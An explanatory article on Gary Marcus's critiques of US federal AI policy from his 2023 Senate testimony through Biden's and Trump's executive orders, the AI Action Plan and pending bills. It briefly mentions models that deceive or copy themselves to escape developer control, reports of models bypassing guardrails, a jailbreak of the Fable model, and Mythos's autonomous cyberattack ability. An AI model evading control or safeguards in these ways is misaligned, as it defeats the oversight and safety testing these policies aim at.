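# Gary Marcus on US federal AI policy under Biden and Trump

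## What Marcus asked of Washington, and what Washington did

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. He has founded AI companies, one of which Uber bought, and writes about AI in his Substack newsletter, *Marcus on AI*. Since 2023 he has regularly criticized US federal AI policy, which in that time has come mostly from presidential orders. Congress has passed a few narrow AI laws but left many other bills unpassed.

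Marcus is best known for his doubts about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text. He told Hendrix in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024) that these systems approximate the world without understanding it, and that they invent facts because they cannot check their own statements. "LLMs are not the way there," he said in AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent skeptic doubles down* (2025). He prefers neurosymbolic AI, which would combine neural networks with the explicit facts and rules of older AI research. He was judging the systems of 2024 and 2025, and capabilities have grown considerably since. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, that is good enough at finding flaws in computer code to worry national security officials.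 Marcus's policy requests do not depend much on who is right about the technology, since there is reason to check a product before release whether it is unreliable or dangerously capable.

Marcus set out his requests at length in *Taming Silicon Valley*, published on 17 September 2024, which also argues that the industry has too much influence over policy. He told Hendrix that he had tried to keep the list of policies as short as possible and ended up with about eleven, including privacy protection, liability, openness about training data, and tests of risks and benefits before wide release. The core of the list came from an earlier Senate hearing.

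### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The committee published the official transcript as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In his opening statement Marcus warned that AI could produce persuasive lies on a new scale. He gave the example of a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and pointed to a nonexistent newspaper article. He said the big companies' preferred plan boiled down to "Trust us". He wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial.

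Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules that they would make as king or queen for a day. He told Marcus to skip the concepts and be specific. Marcus answered with three:

1. A safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. If a product is going to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it."
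2. A nimble monitoring agency that would follow products both before and after release, with the authority to call them back.
3. Money for AI safety research, so that public funding would go to more trustworthy models and to AI that can reason about its own conduct, instead of simply to bigger models.

Kennedy called the safety review "a good one", though he was not sure he agreed with it. Marcus later judged Biden and Trump by these three requests, and pre-release review (an outside check of a model before the public gets it) has stayed at the top of his list. In his June 2026 post *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, he recalled Kennedy's question and again put review first, now calling it "preflight checks".

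Altman went at least as far in his answers to Kennedy. He proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts, as well as specific safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Congress has not passed anything as strict since. By May 2025, AFP reported, Altman had abandoned his calls for caution.

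Marcus and Altman agreed less than it seemed, because they had different triggers for regulation in mind. Marcus thought a product for 100 million people needed a review, whatever it could do. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, rather than for what models could do at the time. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that Congress could set the threshold by computing power or, better, by dangerous abilities such as helping to create new biological agents. ChatGPT as it stood in 2023 would have fallen under Marcus's rule but not Altman's.

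Montgomery opposed creating a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing regulators. Hirono doubted this would work, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. But she also said she could not picture a licensing scheme for a technology this broad.

Senator Richard Durbin asked which existing agency could meet the challenge. Marcus replied that several could do part of the work, but that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation because there were many risks and the field moved fast. He also favoured an international agency, arguing that companies would struggle if countries, or states such as Missouri and California, each had their own rules, because they might have to train a separate, expensive model for each. Supporters of preemption, in which federal law displaces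 state law, have since made much the same complaint.

### Drug approval as the model

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then tests the drug on people, usually in three phases of increasing size, and submits the results to the FDA. The agency's physicians, statisticians and other specialists review the evidence, sometimes with advice from outside experts. The company must show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. The company may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The agency can refuse approval, demand further studies after approval, or withdraw a drug that turns out to be dangerous.

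Marcus mainly draws on this for the burden of proof. He told Hirono that to get a licence, a developer should have to make a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. Scientifically qualified outsiders would then judge whether the developer had addressed enough. A duty to disclose is much weaker, because a company can find a serious danger, report it to the government and release the product anyway. On the day of Biden's order, Marcus wrote in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI* that with drugs "paperwork alone is not enough".

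The analogy is loose. A drug has a stated use, and a trial can measure benefit and harm for that use. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, many of which its maker never planned, so a reviewer can't weigh benefit against harm for just one. Marcus's own example for Hirono illustrates the problem. He said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model reach the internet and source code, which other people built a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. To catch that risk, a reviewer of the plugins would have had to foresee what strangers would make with them. Marcus said that he was no expert on regulators, that the FDA was a model for part of the job, and that the country would probably need elements of several agencies.

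### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies on how to use the powers they have. It cannot create statute law, and a later president can revoke it. Tech Policy Press, analyzing Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, notes that executive orders do not by themselves bind the public, and that agencies carrying them out must still comply with the statutes that govern them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that a president cannot alter funding terms that Congress has set. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, said more bluntly of the same order that the president can do nothing to supply a national standard until Congress drafts one.

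An executive order can bind private companies where an existing statute gives it legal force. Fortune (2023) described Biden's order as legally binding on the most powerful AI companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. That act was enough to let Biden demand information from the companies. But Congress has never set up an approval process for AI models, and a president cannot create one by order.

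When Biden signed his AI executive order, he said, "We still need Congress to act," according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Biden signs AI executive order, the most expansive regulatory attempt yet*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had said the week before that everyone admitted the only real answer was legislation. Industry leaders and analysts quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Biden executive order on artificial intelligence faces enforcement obstacles* also thought the order might lack force without Congress. Marcus hoped for more rules that were "binding, with teeth".

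Marcus looks to Congress because the agency he wants would need a statute before it could refuse a licence or recall a product. In *Taming Silicon Valley* he calls an enduring and empowered agency the single best thing Congress could create, and he gave Hendrix several reasons. Senators are too slow to write a new law each time one model replaces another. They also lack the training, and nobody would want them reviewing the trial data for the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Existing law has gaps too. Defamation, for example, usually depends on intent, which a machine does not have. Marcus allowed that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission were doing good work with the powers they had, but he called the overall arrangement "muddling through" and noted that the executive branch also has limits. He doubted that Congress would act any time soon.

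Orders do have one advantage, which is speed. Biden signed his less than six months after the hearing. It lasted under fifteen months.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which obliged developers of the riskiest foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) to share safety test results with the government.
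- 20 January 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, a step that Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described as the fulfilment of a campaign promise.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which, as Klare recounts, told officials to end the measures that Biden's administration had adopted to regulate advanced models.
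- 1 July 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill the state-law moratorium, a proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.
- 23 July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan, which treated AI as a race, chiefly with China, and called for the removal of regulatory barriers.
- December 2025: Trump signed an order that directed federal officials to act against state AI laws.
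- 2 June 2026: Trump signed an order that asks developers to let the government examine advanced models before release, voluntarily.
- Later in June 2026: The Commerce Department issued an export-control order on AI, which Marcus thought panicked and poorly considered, according to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus slams White House AI policy as disorganized and weak*.

Only one of these events took place in Congress, and there the Senate threw out a proposal without putting a rule in its place.

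In June 2026 the White House moved closer to Marcus's first request than it had been since Trump took office, though only partly for his reasons. In 2023 he had based his case largely on AI's unreliability and the companies' conduct. Klare attributes the administration's change of mind to evidence that advanced models had bypassed their guardrails, the hacking potential of Claude Mythos, and a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's models. Marcus was thrilled by the order but said he could not take credit for it.

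### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has enacted no law that regulates frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, but it has passed narrower measures. A December 2025 tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2025) listed one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 19 May 2025, which targets people who publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent. Tech Policy Press reported that in December 2025 Congress also passed a defence bill with provisions on how the military and the intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

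Broader bills kept stalling through 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both a lack of consensus and Trump's continuing opposition to regulation. By then Kennedy, who had asked Marcus for his three rules, was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on rival bills from Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley.

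The White House chose a voluntary approach. In late September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a continuation of self-regulation. Officials and company leaders agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) repeated that the accord is nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with further steps in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Trump also signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*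 (2026).

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. They differ on how much a developer must do before release:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which makes it the closest in form to drug approval.
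- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against federal standards, even before internal use. Hashim and colleagues think it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

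A regulator within the Commerce Department would still rank below the Cabinet-level body that Marcus described to Durbin. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Congress has enacted none of the three bills, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

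## Should AI models be reviewed before release? Marcus on Biden's 2023 order and Trump's 2026 order

Marcus first assessed Biden's 2023 order from a White House fact sheet, before the order itself came out. He called it "a great start that perhaps doesn't go far enough". He liked how much it covered, from bioweapons and cybersecurity to privacy, bias and workers' rights. He also thought it set a high bar for the British AI summit later that week, whose focus seemed to him to have narrowed mainly to long-term risks.

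Marcus was worried about a passage in the fact sheet that required companies to notify the government when training a foundation model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. They would also have to share the results of all red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. Marcus wanted to know what counted as a serious risk, who would decide, and who would see the results. The final text, in the Federal Register (2023), answers most of these questions.

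### What Biden's order required

Marcus asked whether the duty covered only military purchases or also consumer products, such as a chatbot that acts as a psychiatrist. The duty applied to any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", whoever the customer was. This meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that was very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. The listed examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Bad advice to a patient is a different sort of harm, so the psychiatrist chatbot would probably have been covered only if its underlying model met the definition.

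The Commerce Department was to decide which models had to report, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence. Until it set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the cutoff was 10^23. Marcus had predicted that companies would argue their products fell short of the risk threshold. A count of operations is hard to dispute, though a company can try to stay under the cutoff.

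Only the federal government would see the results, since the reporting section has no provision for publishing them or showing them to outside scientists. Marcus had also asked what would happen if scientists foresaw a risk that the company had not tested properly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidance on red-team tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of whatever tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had never tested for a danger had no results to report.

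The final text supports Marcus's main objection, that a company could report a danger and still release the model. Companies had to describe what they had done to reduce the risks, but the reporting section gave Commerce no power to delay or block a release.

A few minutes after posting, Marcus added a note about a loophole that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, had pointed out to him. He called it "big enough to sail an aircraft carrier through". The rule applied only to foundation models, which many AI systems don't use, including (at least until recently) most driverless cars. A company could also add other components and say that its product was not a foundation model. The final text kept the limit to foundation models and narrowed it further, so Cummings was right about the cars. Relabelling a product would have been harder than Marcus feared, because the interim threshold covered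 "any model" above the operation count.

The threshold is now too high to cover some frontier models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Biden's interim rule would not have required Anthropic to report on those models. However, Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Commerce could also have lowered the threshold, since the order told it to update the conditions regularly.

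According to 凤凰网, McCandlish said that a 10^26 cutoff on its own could miss capable models, and that Anthropic itself had been proposing a lower cutoff of 10^25 since June. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do.

### Trump's order of June 2026

Trump had already revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His own order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about cybersecurity, especially defending government networks and patching software flaws. The part on new models gave officials 60 days to do two things.

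The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early, to help strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order sets no separate period before release to the public. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

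BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the final order cut the window from 90 days to 30 but was otherwise much the same as the drafts that industry had complained about. Trump had called off a signing event in May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to hinder the country's lead over China, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) reported in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that after he signed, the White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models.

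Marcus was delighted with Trump's order on the day it was signed. He raised no objection to its terms and hoped only that any such oversight would be bipartisan and in the public interest. Eleven days later, in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, he still called the order a step in the right direction but found its testing provisions too weak and too narrow. He wrote that companies could ignore the provisions, "defeating the purpose of the order", and that the provisions covered little beyond cybersecurity. For example, he wrote, the order addressed basically none of the harms alleged in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, the first by a state.

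The criticism of 13 June is the better reading of the order. The order's voluntary character and its clause against licensing were already visible on 2 June, and they make it very different from drug approval. In 2023 Marcus asked on the first day how much of Biden's order would be binding, and Trump's order is weaker on that point. It is stronger in another respect that matters to Marcus, because government testers can get access to the model itself, whereas under Biden's order the government received the results of the company's own tests.

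### The Commerce order and what Mythos could do

A letter that Anthropic had received the evening before prompted the post of 13 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. By the end of the month, the Commerce Department had authorized their release to specific trusted partners.

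Marcus called the letter bad policy and bad politics. As he understood it, the government panicked after Amazon showed officials that users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. He thought this reaction was naive, since people can jailbreak essentially every system built on a large language model. He wrote that no industry can thrive under a government that looks arbitrary and capricious.

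An administration official gave Axios a different account, saying that officials had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the formal letter followed after the company declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government did not publish the letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, which seems fair.

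Marcus also thought Anthropic had largely brought this on itself by "overselling doom and their own wares" and by repeatedly calling for export controls. The charge of overselling is hard to sustain for hacking. In April, Anthropic withheld an earlier version, Mythos Preview, from the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks without human direction. That alone proves little, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also generates good publicity. But after Anthropic disclosed the model's abilities to the federal cybersecurity agency and a coalition of companies, others acted on the warning in a coordinated defensive effort. This account comes from an article Marcus co-wrote a month before he made the charge, *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* (Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques, 2026). The article described Mythos as a new category of risk and included models that can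 produce cyber exploits on their own in "the one area where federal action is genuinely needed".

The safeguards at issue were meant to limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and bypassing them matters more the better the model is at those tasks. So the fact that every model can be jailbroken doesn't settle much either. This doesn't support the predictions about the end of civilization that Marcus was also mocking, or make the Commerce letter a sensible response.

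### One danger under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer plans to launch a chatbot in March and finds in January that the model behind it can break into hospital computer systems without help.

Under the kind of approval process Marcus proposed in 2023, the developer could not launch without the agency's permission. It would have to include the finding in its safety case and argue that the benefits still outweighed the danger. Independent scientists would examine that argument, and the agency could refuse approval or require a fix and a new round of tests, which might well last beyond March. If the danger came to light only after the launch, the agency could recall the product.

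Under the interim rule in Biden's order, the developer would have to report to the Commerce Department only if training took more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer. The report would include the results of the developer's hacking tests and describe what it had done about them. Officials could then warn the hospitals or pressure the developer, but it could still launch in March with the problem unfixed.

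Review is voluntary under Trump's order, so the developer may launch without it. The developer may instead ask the NSA whether the model is covered and let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government may then choose trusted partners, perhaps including hospitals, to get early access and fix their systems. If everyone cooperates, the hospitals could end up better protected than under Biden's order, whose reporting rules had no such step.

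If the danger is instead that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the first two outcomes stay the same. Under Trump's order, the developer would have no obvious place to report the problem, because the NSA's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities.

When Anthropic declined to pause in June, the government used export controls, and the effect was close to a recall. Marcus had asked the Senate for an agency with the power to recall products. In June he objected to how the government acted, saying it moved hastily, with no visible standard and little thought for the consequences.

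### The case against mandatory review

Opponents worry most about delay. Developers release new models every few months, and Trump and much of the industry think each week of waiting helps China. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, accepts that too little regulation could also turn out badly, but he warned in May that a bloated bureaucracy would hurt the United States in the AI race. This objection helped produce the voluntary 30-day window in Trump's order. How long a mandatory review would take depends on the standard of proof, and Marcus has not given a figure in his posts on the two orders. If a review took years, as drug trials do, it would finish after the developer had replaced the model.

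A second objection, made by Sonnenfeld and colleagues, was that no federal agency yet had enough capacity to evaluate models under mandatory approval. The government does have some capacity. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments before release. Limited capacity is a reason to build more before making approval compulsory, but it hardly justifies ruling out compulsory approval altogether.

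The centre's independence is a more awkward matter for Marcus, who wants independent scientists to judge models. In November its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and a reviewer that answers to the president's staff would not be independent. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. The Commerce letter makes that worry easier to understand, and a licensing agency would add to the government's leverage unless Congress wrote strict limits into the law.

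Long reviews are also expensive, and a start-up may not survive one that a company with thousands of staff can absorb. Sonnenfeld and colleagues estimated that only four or five firms could afford the overhead of mandatory approval, which would widen their lead over everyone else. Exempting small developers would help, but if more efficient training keeps making dangerous models cheaper to build, an exemption based on size or computing power will let more of those models avoid review.

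### Marcus's article against mandatory approval

These last objections carry Marcus's own name. The *Fortune* article of 15 May 2026, which he wrote with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management and Stephen Henriques, proposed a way to judge AI bills. Lawmakers should first ask whether existing law already covers the harm, then weigh costs against benefits, and finally apply four tests to the rule's design. Mandatory approval of frontier models failed three of the four:

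- Targeting, meaning that the rule should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. Most harms arise when someone deploys a model, the article argued, and not from the decision to release it.
- Counterfactual durability, which asks whether the harm would happen anyway through substitutes. Users could turn to open-source models outside the regulated perimeter.
- Enforceability, because no agency could yet carry out the evaluations.

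The article added that "perhaps a better version could be formulated". It said a narrower version would pass, one that followed the pattern of the testing centre's voluntary agreements and evaluated models for offensive cyber capabilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

Trump's order, less than three weeks later, came fairly close to the version Marcus's article had endorsed. It was voluntary and confined to a specific capability, although it left out the biological and other weapons risks. Marcus then faulted it for being voluntary and narrow. In a post on 13 June, he wanted the government to look at models before mass deployment "in a comprehensive way considering the full range of known risks". That is broader than what the article had endorsed, and he did not mention the article or answer its three objections in the post.

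The two positions can be partly reconciled. Co-written articles are often compromises, and in June Marcus asked that government "look at" models, which need not mean approving them. He would also review whatever is about to reach a very large public, whereas the article criticized requiring approval for frontier models as such. Reviewing the product as people will use it answers some of the complaint about targeting. But a review based on audience size would not have covered Mythos Preview, which was dangerous while hardly anyone had access to it, so he would need a second trigger based on capability.

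The remaining disagreement is about timing. Florida sued OpenAI without waiting for a federal AI statute, which fits the article's advice to try existing law first. Marcus drew the opposite lesson from the suit, that states can sue only after someone has been hurt. Both points are sound, but review before release requires an agency that can foresee the harm, and the article had said that no such agency existed. If Marcus still holds both views, the consistent position would be to build testing capacity first, then require review for the most serious dangers and widen the requirement later, though he has not said this in either piece.

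### His statements since July 2026

Since the summer, Marcus has pressed for binding rules and more openness. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that Trump was regulating AI through a secret framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. If he is right, the government has gone beyond the voluntary scheme in the June order. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued to see the framework, and the government produced 132 pages with nearly all of the substance blacked out. The question Marcus raised in 2023, about who decides and on what grounds, was still unanswered.

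On 29 September, the day technology executives met Trump to discuss AI, Marcus argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. A week later he warned that AI would cause deaths and called the White House's safety frameworks insufficient (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

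## Is AI overregulated? Marcus on the revocation, the Action Plan and state laws

The Trump administration took office with the opposite worry, that government would hold AI back. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed senior officials to draw up a plan for doing so, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and having AI's growth benefit workers. He warned that too much regulation could cripple a fast-growing industry.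 *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described the speech as a rebuke to Europe's efforts to curb AI's risks.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 emphasized China more. Its introduction compared AI to the space race and predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economically and militarily. At the launch, Trump also complained about state regulation. The AI writer Zvi, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, quotes him calling for a single federal standard, "not 50 different states regulating this industry of the future".

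The argument is that rules cause delays, that a rival will take advantage of those delays, and that a single state's rules can slow down the whole country. It applies to future rules as much as existing ones.

### What the revocation ended

Revoking Biden's order ended developers' duty to report on their riskiest models. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make that duty permanent but never finished it, so there was no regulation left to enforce.

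Revoking Biden's order did not erase work that agencies had already completed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published its guidance on the risks of generative AI in July 2024, and companies could keep using it. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up after the order, kept operating and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A pilot programme that gave academic researchers computing power and data also continued, and the Action Plan proposed to build on it. The January replacement order told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind only what conflicted with the new policy.

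No January 2025 comment by Marcus on the revocation has been found. The revocation ended a reporting duty that he had already considered too weak. He came closest to discussing it in an open letter that May, which described federal AI law as "only executive orders that seem to come and go with the tides".

### Marcus's reply to Vance

Marcus answered the Paris speech the same day, in *Everything I warned about in Taming Silicon Valley*. He called the phrase "excessive regulation" sophistry, because any field can have excessive regulation by definition. He wrote that Vance had no evidence of too much regulation in the United States, which arguably had "almost none at all". He predicted that the new administration would do everything it could to protect businesses "and nothing to protect individuals". He agreed with Vance that authoritarian uses of AI, such as China's, were a real worry, but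 added that American models would do nothing to stop them.

The claim that there was almost no regulation is largely accurate at the federal level. In February 2025 no federal statute regulated frontier models, and Biden's reporting requirement was no longer in force. General laws on consumer protection, discrimination and medical devices still applied to products that used AI, but Congress had not written them with AI in mind.

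The claim holds up less well for the states. According to Marcus's own open letter three months later, 31 states, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands had enacted AI legislation or resolutions in 2024 alone, and at least 27 states had passed laws on deepfakes. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. But the 2024 total includes resolutions, advisory councils and grant programmes, which don't restrict anyone. Colorado's law on AI in consequential decisions about consumers and employees, the most ambitious on the list, had not yet taken effect.

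So Marcus was right that Vance had not shown the United States to be overregulated. But the shortage of American rules doesn't fully answer a speech aimed largely at Europe, or a worry about future rules. By May 2026, the title of the *Fortune* article Marcus co-wrote referred to 1,200 AI bills.

His prediction about individuals was too sweeping. Three months later Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. The administration has been less willing to let states impose duties on the companies that make the tools. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its suit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures, which carries a penalty of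 $500,000 per violation.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan is 28 pages long and has more than 90 recommended actions, which fall under three pillars:

- **Accelerate AI innovation.** Agencies look for federal rules that hinder AI and work to remove them. The government also promotes open models, wider adoption, worker training and AI research.
- **Build American AI infrastructure.** Data centres, chip factories and power plants get faster permits, and the electricity grid and cyber defences get attention.
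- **Lead in international AI diplomacy and security.** The United States exports its AI to allies, enforces its controls on chip exports more strictly, and tests frontier models for national security risks.

Under the plan's first pillar, the Office of Management and Budget is to work with agencies that award discretionary AI funding so that they "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and give less to states whose rules might make the funding less effective. The plan adds that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. It defines neither "AI regulatory climate" nor "prudent laws", so the measure's effect on a state depends on the officials applying it.

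Other parts of the plan came closer to what safety researchers wanted. It called for a government programme on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), on controlling AI systems and on making them withstand attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with their developers. Zvi welcomed this, but asked how officials would ensure they tested models before release and what they would do if they found a problem. The plan didn't address either question, though Trump's order of June 2026 partly addressed the first.

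Opinions differed on how much these provisions mattered. In *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025) of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the plan a decisive turn away from oversight. In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the privacy group EPIC thought the funding measure revived parts of the state-law moratorium that the Senate had just rejected. The digital rights group Public Knowledge said in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* that the plan gave companies free rein, but credited the plan's work on evaluation and interpretability.

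Several writers who worry about AI safety had expected worse. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, in the newsletter Transformer, pointed out that the plan did not propose a full moratorium on state laws and that safety groups and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen could both support it. Zvi thought the proposals were far better than the rhetoric around them. He usually objected that a provision was too weak to achieve its purpose, and he noted that the plan never mentioned artificial general intelligence or the risk of losing control of AI.

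The safety writers were pleased that the government would learn more about dangerous models, while the critics were alarmed that it would ask so little of the companies. The critics were right about that, since nothing in the plan obliges a developer to test a model or withhold it. EPIC's reading of the funding measure also now looks more accurate than Transformer's, because Trump openly targeted state laws in December.

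Marcus is not known to have commented on the plan in July or August 2025, so his verdict on it is unknown. In 2023 he had asked Senator Kennedy for three things: a mandatory safety review, an agency with the power to recall products, and public money for safer AI and for something other than bigger models. The plan contained neither of the first two. It partly met the third by recommending investment in safety research and in "new and transformative paradigms".

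### The fight over state laws

Marcus's main campaign of 2025 was against a moratorium on state AI laws, a provision in a federal budget bill. It would have bound cities as well as states and covered laws on automated decisions as well as on AI models. In May, Marcus and eight Democratic state legislators from seven states published an open letter warning that the moratorium would block state rules on election deepfakes and discriminatory lending and offer nothing in their place. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues) is the full version, and *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025) is a shorter one.

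Some of the letter's claims were overstated. It said the provision would undo all state privacy law, yet much of that law governs personal data whether or not AI is involved. It also argued that the provision probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. But Congress has power over interstate commerce and often uses it to override state law. The letter addressed this objection in advance and predicted years of lawsuits.

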